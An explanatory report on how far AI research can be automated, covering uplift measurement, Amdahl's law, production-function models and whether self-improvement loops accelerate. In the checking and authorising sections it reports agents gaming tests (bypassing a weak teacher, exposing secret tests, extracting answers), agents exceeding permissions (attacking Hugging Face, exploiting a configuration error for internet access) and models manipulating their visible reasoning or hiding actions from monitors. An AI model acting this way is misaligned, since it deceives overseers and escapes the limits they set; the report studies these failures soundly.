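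A score after every attempt replaces some supervision, because the agent can see whether it is getting closer and discard failures without having to judge them. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues received only reviews, from which they could learn that something was wrong but not whether their next idea was any better.

It is still unclear how much of AI research can be scored this way. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, agents could take over most of the work fairly soon. People would still have to choose which scores to pursue, and a bad choice would misdirect thousands of hours of automated work.

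### Checking the result

A high score is useful only if the agent earned it honestly. In Anthropic's April study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each math problem was usually correct, so it bypassed the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer every time. Another agent, whose model had to predict whether pieces of code were correct, ran the code against some tests and read off the answers. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results.

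In the August study, a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent. Even a rate this low can matter when agents make hundreds of attempts and researchers keep the one that scores highest, because its score may come from cheating that nobody caught.

Cheating can also make an agent's ability almost impossible to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had, for example, hidden code in its trial submissions that exposed the secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its 50 per cent time horizon depends enormously on how METR treats these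 attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives estimates for the model that range from roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 to nearly seven working weeks, depending on how cheating is counted. Counting it as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for answers it found but did not work out. Excluding the attempts in which it cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

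METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

A researcher who delegates work has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A program that passes all its tests may have solved the problem or exploited the tests, and someone has to look at how it works to find out. Honest agents need checking too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that, even if no agent sabotages the work, automated alignment research could look convincing while containing critical errors that both people and AI miss. The danger is greatest in tasks with no clear test of success. A company might then train a more powerful model, wrongly believing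 it had made the model safe.

Claude produces so much code that human review now limits how fast Anthropic can work, and staff also have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change before it enters the company's codebase. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public website. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds something to human checking, but it would have missed the other two-thirds.

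AI could take over the checking if its judgements were reliable and its errors differed from those of the AI that did the work. The study by Kirgis and colleagues offers only weak evidence that AI is close to meeting these conditions. The agents' reviewing tool approved neither of the two bad papers, but because the agents produced no good paper, nobody knows whether it would have approved one. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight.

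Anthropic says that any use of automated researchers will require tests they can't tamper with, and people to inspect their results and methods. It also warns that the methods could become harder for people to understand, in which case checking them would take longer as agents improved.

### Authorising actions

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 because its agents had gone beyond what people had allowed. In July, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it paused one form of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026).

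*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed another set of incidents. Agents searching US government websites over the summer had exceeded their instructions. In one case, they collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access.

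A lack of skill did not cause either pause. Getting around a restriction takes skill, so better agents may need closer control over what they are allowed to do. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". OpenAI monitors its agents partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

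Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither evaluator has verified the fixes.

Restricting one model does not necessarily stop research as a whole. In August, OpenAI tightened security around the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the number of chips assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved other models onto many of those chips, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. The restrictions therefore reduced training of the most capable models much more than they reduced training overall.

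Companies could stop requiring human authorisation if they had monitoring they trusted and safeguards that agents could not escape, but they might not want to. Pachocki argues that the main challenge is to automate AI research while keeping people involved in it. Laws could also require human approval even if companies did not. AI research might then not be fully automated even when it could be, because people would still decide whether to start a training run or release a model.

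### What it costs to delegate a task

The time supervision takes determines how much a researcher gains from an agent. Suppose a task would take her four hours by hand. Instead, she spends 10 minutes briefing an agent and 20 minutes reviewing its work. There is a 30 per cent chance that the work needs correcting, which takes her another hour. Corrections therefore take an average of 18 minutes per task (30 per cent of 60), bringing her total to 48 minutes instead of 240. She can get through five times as many such tasks in the same time.

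If the agent never made a mistake, the 18 minutes would disappear, but she would still spend half an hour on the briefing and the review, so the gain would rise only from fivefold to eightfold. A faster agent would bring her results sooner without saving her any more time. To gain more than eightfold on this task, she would have to brief the agent more quickly or trust its work with less review.

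Distrust can take up more of her time than the agent's mistakes do. If she suspects that agents like this one sometimes cheat on their tests, she might spend an hour on the review instead of 20 minutes. With the original 30 per cent chance of a correction, each task then takes 88 minutes of her time and the gain falls below threefold, even if this agent has never cheated.

Longer tasks increase the gain if supervision time doesn't grow in proportion. An eight-hour task that still needed only 48 minutes of supervision would give a tenfold gain. But if the time spent briefing, reviewing and correcting doubles whenever the task length doubles, the gain stays fivefold.

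## How the remaining human work limits the speed of research

In a research project, people still have to supervise agents and do the tasks that AI can't do at all. The time this takes limits how fast the project can go, however fast the agents become. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described the same limit, now called Amdahl's law, in computers that split a calculation among many processors. Anthropic calls its bottleneck in human code review a textbook example of the law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

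### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 hours without AI. People still have to do 20 hours of the work at their old speed, and AI does the other 80 hours' worth ten times faster, in 8 hours. The project now takes 28 hours, so it goes 3.6 times as fast. If *s* is the share of the work that stays human and *k* is how many times faster AI does the rest, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

The two terms in the brackets are the time people take and the time AI takes, as fractions of the original total. As *k* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*s*.

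| Share that stays human (s) | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 33.6 | 50 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

Going from 98 to 99 per cent automation halves the human work, which doubles the limit on the project's speed-up from 50 to 100 times. Automating the last 1 per cent removes the limit. At 99 per cent, increasing AI's speed from 100 to 1,000 times a person's raises the project's speed-up from 50 to 91 times, and another tenfold increase raises it only to 99. With no human work left, each tenfold increase in AI's speed makes the whole project ten times faster.

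Automating the last 1 per cent of the work matters much less while AI is relatively slow. If agents work ten times as fast as people, it raises the speed-up only from 9.2 to 10. A company might reasonably leave that work to its staff for now, and find a few years later that it has become the main obstacle to faster research.

The formula assumes that a researcher waits while the agents work. If she starts other projects in the meantime, her output depends only on her own hours. With a human share of 20 per cent, she can finish five projects in the time one used to take, even if each takes 28 hours from start to finish. The human share must also include the time she spends briefing agents and checking their work, so a task can add to *s* even when AI does it.

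### When code can stand in for judgement

Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of human work. But if code and experiments become very cheap, a researcher may be able to try ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Economists describe such trade-offs with a *constant-elasticity-of-substitution* production function, or CES for short. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies it to the work of an AI researcher:

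Y = [β·C^ρ + (1 − β)·O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code and O is the amount of everything else, such as thinking and writing. β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median answer he gets when he asks people. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily code can replace the other work.

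If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term containing C shrinks towards zero as code becomes plentiful, and output depends almost entirely on the other work. If σ is above 1, the term containing C keeps growing and output grows with it. If σ is exactly 1, the function becomes Cobb–Douglas, in which output is C^β × O^(1 − β). With β at one half, output then doubles whenever the amount of code quadruples, without any upper limit.

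A researcher whose coding speeds up can also spend fewer hours on it and more on the rest of her job. Allowing for this, Kwa derives her uplift, U, when AI makes coding *g* times faster and leaves everything else unchanged:

U = [β·g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

With β at one half, the formula gives these values:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Coding 10 times faster | Coding 100 times faster | Coding unlimited |
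|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (code can't replace other work) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | 50.5 | No limit |

The row for an elasticity of 0 is Amdahl's law with a human share of 50 per cent, which limits the speedup to twofold. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is fourfold. Once coding takes no time, the researcher can do twice as much of the other work, and unlimited code doubles the value of that work.

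Kwa argues that the growth in Anthropic's code is evidence against an elasticity of 0. At that elasticity, code is useless without a fixed amount of other work, so staff who had spent half their time coding could use at most twice as much code, but Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much. Kwa also thinks it reasonable to believe that AI has made coding less than 23 times faster and that staff still spend more than 17 per cent of their time on it. In his model, this puts the elasticity at 0.5 or higher.

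With an elasticity of 0.5, a researcher's output would still be capped at four times its old level, so Kwa's argument weakens the strictest form of Amdahl's law but does not show that the limit is gone. Kwa also assumes that staff write code only when it is the best use of their time.

### How much of the work has to stay human

The value of *s* in Amdahl's law should be based on the least human time needed to do the research well. Records of how researchers spend their time now are the obvious source for an estimate, but they show current habits rather than that minimum.

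Suppose a team spends 10 per cent of its hours in meetings to choose experiments. If the meetings still take that long after everything else is automated, the team can go at most ten times as fast, by Amdahl's law. But the team may hold those meetings only because each experiment takes a week of somebody's work. If agents can run one overnight, the team can skip the meeting and try all the candidates. It could also approve a month's experiments at once, or write rules for choosing them and let the agents apply them. If the human work falls to 2 per cent of the original hours, the limit rises from ten times the original speed to fifty.

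An *s* taken from time records can also be too low, which makes the predicted speed-up too high. A researcher may work out what an experiment means while writing the code for it. Her records would count those hours as coding, but she would still have to do the thinking after an agent took over the code.

People also change which tasks they do when AI speeds up some of them. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests (proposed changes to code). Each takes an hour, so she produces four of each. If AI halves the time a pull request takes, the same work takes six hours instead of eight. This is an uplift of 1.33, which is also what Amdahl's law gives.

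But she still works eight hours. If she keeps dividing them equally, she now produces four documents and eight pull requests. These would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the uplift measured on her new tasks is 1.5. The increase in the value of her work is between 1.33 and 1.5, depending on how well pull requests can replace documents.

The gap between the measures of uplift widens as AI gets faster. In a second example from METR, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one. The uplift is 1.67 on the mix of tasks people did before AI and 3 on the mix they do now, and for one simple definition of value the true gain is 2.24. Amdahl's law, applied to how people divided their time before AI, therefore understates the gain, while asking people how long their current work would have taken without AI overstates it.

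Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, derive this ordering from a model of a person who divides limited time among tasks to get the most value. The ordering can fail if people misjudge how much AI helps them. The paper calls work whose apparent uplift far exceeds its value "Cadillac tasks". For example, an interactive chart that takes an hour with AI instead of a week by hand is 40 times faster to make, but it isn't worth a week of research if nobody would have spent a week on it.

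### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to choose at random which tasks people can use AI for. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose tasks from their own projects. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

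That result is for tools that are now well over a year old. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took the original developers 18 per cent less time (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new developers 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include no change.

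The second trial probably missed much of AI's benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

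Even the time developers spent on tasks was hard to measure, because some worked on something else while their agents ran. METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

Both trials studied developers maintaining existing software, not research at an AI company, so they show little about how AI affects the way researchers choose experiments or interpret results. The first trial's most lasting lesson is that skilled people can misjudge whether AI makes them faster or slower.

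### What people report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much more value they produced with AI, not only how much faster they worked. For example, it asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

The median answers to the three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer on speed was 3 times, as one would expect if people were using AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The median estimate of the gain in value was 1.3 times for March 2025, and the median prediction for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

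METR doubts that the true gains are this large. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged themselves. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

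Staff at Anthropic report a larger uplift, with a median of about 4 times in a March 2026 Slack poll of 130 people. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about how long their new tasks would have taken without AI, which inflates the gain in the same way as the engineer's extra pull requests.

METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence about the model. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument did not account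 for how AI might speed up research considerably before fully automating it.

### Estimating uplift from code

Code records avoid the problem of asking people to imagine working without AI. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and asked language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each accepted change without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8 per cent of the days they contributed in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

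Nobody could have done that much in a day by hand, so AI clearly increased what these engineers produced on their busiest days. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

More code does not bring a proportional increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Amdahl's law predicts such a gap if the steps between writing code and releasing it have sped up much less than the writing.

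Kwa tries to estimate research uplift from the increase in code output. In the Cobb–Douglas case, a researcher who produces eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else has an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The estimate stays within 3 per cent of 2.8 for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2. This is because, if the elasticity is low, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce so much code, while if it is high, a smaller speed-up was worth more. If AI helps less with high-stakes code than with routine scripts, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

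The argument is weaker where it assumes that eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's for the same job, the eightfold increase becomes a 4.4-fold increase, and the uplift falls to about 2.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Claude was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, and Kwa has heard that the newer models aren't much wordier. But his METR colleague Nate Rush thinks the amount of real code may have risen only about 2.5 times, after allowing for wordiness and for code of very little value. That would make the uplift about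 1.6 by Kwa's formula.

Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5, and he thinks AI's help with other tasks could push the true figure higher. Others at METR disagree with him. Claude checked his mathematics, but no second person did. His estimate is still more useful than a raw count of lines of code, because he states what would have to be true for the uplift to be lower.

### From one researcher to the whole company

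Making every researcher 2.5 times as productive would make AI improve less than 2.5 times as fast, because research also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which raises researcher productivity to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. With computing power unchanged, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require making them about 3.5 times as productive.

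This might explain how Anthropic's staff could feel much more productive while the company denied that its pace had doubled. In April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said AI's effect was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall progress. It said the gains were concentrated in engineering rather than in research judgement. The company later said that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

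By August the company was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

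METR's assessment in November relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this acceleration. It also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, so any remaining human work had not yet stopped the acceleration.

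NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the doubling applies to "well specified tasks" and that there is some disagreement within METR's team. Benchmarks consist mainly of such tasks, so progress on work without a clear goal could be slower. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published report had several plausible interpretations.

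Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain with the company's most capable internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If that figure were right, Greenblatt's formula would predict that research as a whole had sped up nearly fourfold, about twice what METR found. Either the staff overestimated their gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or something other than their own work slowed research more than the formula predicts.

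METR's estimate does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement that AI had not doubled the company's pace. If the pace had doubled and 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. But at the top of METR's range, AI alone would have raised it to well over double. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release and is insufficient for measuring the trend.

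## Whether automated research can speed itself up, and what computing power allows

Better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. If each turn of this loop gains more than the last, progress keeps accelerating, even at a company that hires nobody and buys no more chips. If each turn gains less, the extra speed fades. Either can happen whether or not AI research is fully automated. A company with no human researchers could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than its AI's ability to find them, while a company that still needed a few people could accelerate.

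### The three links of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. Research effort here combines people, AI agents and experimental compute in one quantity. Each link has an elasticity, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the three multiply to more than 1:

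return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. This figure already includes the effect of ideas becoming harder to find.

Suppose a company discovers a trick that makes its algorithms 10 per cent more efficient. If the three elasticities multiply to 0.5, the better AI that results leads to a further gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains add up to about 20 per cent, twice the original. If the product is 1.2, the later gains are 12 per cent, then 14.4 per cent, and they keep growing unless something outside the loop stops them.

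Cunningham and colleagues have rough figures for two of the links. When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency and effort to have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. They use 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The 6.5 figure comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power, and it assumes that better algorithms help in the same way as more computing power.

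They have "almost no evidence" on the remaining link, how strongly research effort responds to capability, so they work out how strong it would have to be. If this elasticity is ε, then 1 × ε × 6.5 exceeds 1 when ε is above about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to add about 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

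Anthropic probably hasn't gained that much per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Even if the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 were accurate and came entirely from those 16 points, it would amount to about 9 per cent per point. The product of the three elasticities would then be 0.56, which would turn a 10 per cent improvement into about 23 per cent but would not sustain the acceleration.

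### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The threshold of 15 per cent depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The threefold yearly figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Anson Ho of Epoch AI put the figure at tenfold in 2026, counting every stage of development. Cunningham and colleagues also list slower estimates for pretraining, of 2.5 times a year for the largest models and 1.5 times for small ones. Simple arithmetic gives the threshold for each, if research effort triples every year in all four cases:

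| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort required per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

A fourfold uplift over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which is above the lowest of these thresholds but below the other three. A twofold uplift, closer to what METR's survey of technical workers found, is about 4 per cent per point, which is below all four. On these inputs, whether AI research is already accelerating itself depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right and how much to trust Anthropic's staff.

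The tenfold estimate calls for caution, because algorithms may have improved faster recently as a result of companies putting more into improving them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort had also grown tenfold a year, the return to research would be 1 again and the threshold would go back to 15 per cent.

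Uplift also overstates how much research effort grows, because that effort depends on computing power too. In Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, researcher productivity has an exponent of 0.55, so a fourfold uplift multiplies research effort by only about 2.1. That is an increase of 5 per cent per ECI point, which is below even the 7 per cent threshold.

However, an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's staff reported twice as much uplift from the company's best internal model in late 2026 as from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had also doubled, the loop would pass the 15 per cent threshold as long as the two models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart, or within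 2.5 points using Greenblatt's exponent. METR gave little weight to these staff reports, but the calculation shows the need to measure how much the latest few points of capability help research.

In a note for METR, two of the economists behind the calibration call it "very loose" and a first draft. They list several reasons an acceleration might not last, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

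### A calculation based on time horizons

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out an odd consequence of treating research effort as one quantity: some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one.

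Tadepalli avoids this by separating two kinds of progress. He defines *capability* as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* as how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers does not grow. With people and chips fixed, research keeps accelerating only if the return to each kind of progress is above 1.

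Tadepalli estimates the return on capability by assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He takes the spread of task lengths from METR's test suite and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. If people still did 20 per cent of the work, one doubling would leave them with 8 per cent and the next with about 3 per cent. The human share never reaches zero, but progress can still accelerate, because each reduction in that share raises the limit that human work sets on the pace of research. In this model, the acceleration depends on how fast the human share shrinks.

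Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency figure means that doubling all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the minimum of 2 times needed to sustain the next doubling. He then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of cases. He warns that this is not a probability, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

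He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker of the two, which it was in 80 per cent of the draws. How fast efficiency improves also matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

The efficiency estimate could easily fall below the threshold. Tadepalli measures the growth of research input by the number of staff at AI companies, which has risen about 2.4 times a year. With the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues assume for all research inputs, the return on efficiency would have been about 0.84. The capability estimate is further above the threshold, but if real research includes more very long tasks than METR's suite does, each doubling of the horizon automates a smaller share of it. At the low end of Tadepalli's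 range, that share is about 30 per cent instead of 60.

### Spurts that run out

AI will probably improve some algorithms much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a burst of progress that ends by itself. Suppose that training a model requires two processes whose costs add up, and that AI can improve only the second. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows from

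1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose two processes cost $1 million each. If AI makes the second one ten times as efficient, the total falls from $2 million to $1.1 million. If AI makes it free, the total is still $1 million, so unlimited progress on half of the problem only doubles overall efficiency. If the second process had accounted for 90 per cent of the original cost, the limit would have been tenfold. While efficiency is rising quickly towards its limit, progress could look exactly like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

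A spurt can also end because an algorithm approaches a natural limit. One example is a kernel, a small program that carries out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50 per cent of the chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still be far from their limits.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where ideas are easy to check, such as ways to make an existing model run faster. A new architecture, or basic design for the model, is much harder to check. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up of its training code was an easily checked improvement, so it is little evidence of whether AI can also find better architectures.

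One experiment suggests that agents run out of easy improvements quickly. METR researchers had an agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible, and compared its progress with what people achieve for the same money. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. METR estimates that human contributors keep finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agent's results come from a single run on a problem that many people had already worked on, so progress may stall at a different point on other problems or with newer models.

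### How fast a strong loop could go

Even when the loop passes the threshold, each cycle takes time. A company has to turn a discovery into a training run, wait for the run to finish, test the new model and put it to work on research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay in a model with a threshold much like that of Cunningham and colleagues. Burtsev calls the strength of the loop its reproduction number, the term epidemiologists use for the number of people each infected person infects. When this number is above 1, small gains grow from one cycle to the next.

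In Burtsev's model, such a gain can grow no faster than the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the length of the delay. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a full cycle takes six months, a gain in capability can double at most once about every ten months, however many agents the company runs. Cutting the cycle to three months would halve that time.

In the simplest version of his model, spending more on research speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop has passed the threshold. For example, the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic could come from a loop whose reproduction number is still below 1. A loop just above 1 could also be too slow at first for anyone to notice.

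Running more agents at once also brings diminishing returns. Growth models usually account for this by raising research effort to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, four times as much effort doubles the pace of discovery and 100 times as much raises it tenfold. Some effort is lost because agents duplicate each other's work. Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents, for example, soon settled on similar ideas unless the researchers gave them different starting points. Agents also lose time waiting, because they can't design the second experiment until they have the result of the first. Burtsev notes that such limits may constrain research before the length of the development cycle does.

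Companies also learn from one another, which can push the industry over a threshold that no single company has reached. Suppose there are two similar companies, and each 10 per cent gain at one leads to a further 7 per cent gain at the same company and 4 per cent at the other. On its own, each has a reproduction number of 0.7. If both improve by 10 per cent, each gains 11 per cent in the next cycle, so together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Measurements inside one company would miss this effect, as would the calibration for Anthropic above.

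### Experiments need chips

Most ideas about AI have to be tested in experiments, and experiments use chips. Computing power could therefore limit progress even if AI can keep adding research effort, as assumed so far. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that never became part of a product, and 10 per cent to final training runs.

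Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that ten times as much computing power would make the project perhaps five times as fast. Greenblatt's formula, which raises computing power to an exponent of 0.45, would make it only 2.8 times as fast.

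Automated researchers also run on chips, which leaves less computing power for the experiments they propose. But an agent can save computing power by catching a bug before a large run or stopping a hopeless one early, whoever had the idea for the run. Inference Magazine therefore goes too far in concluding that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of its best human researcher. The share of OpenAI's research computing power that goes to coding agents has grown 100-fold, which suggests that the company finds the agents worth the computing power they use.

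Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, then computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes.

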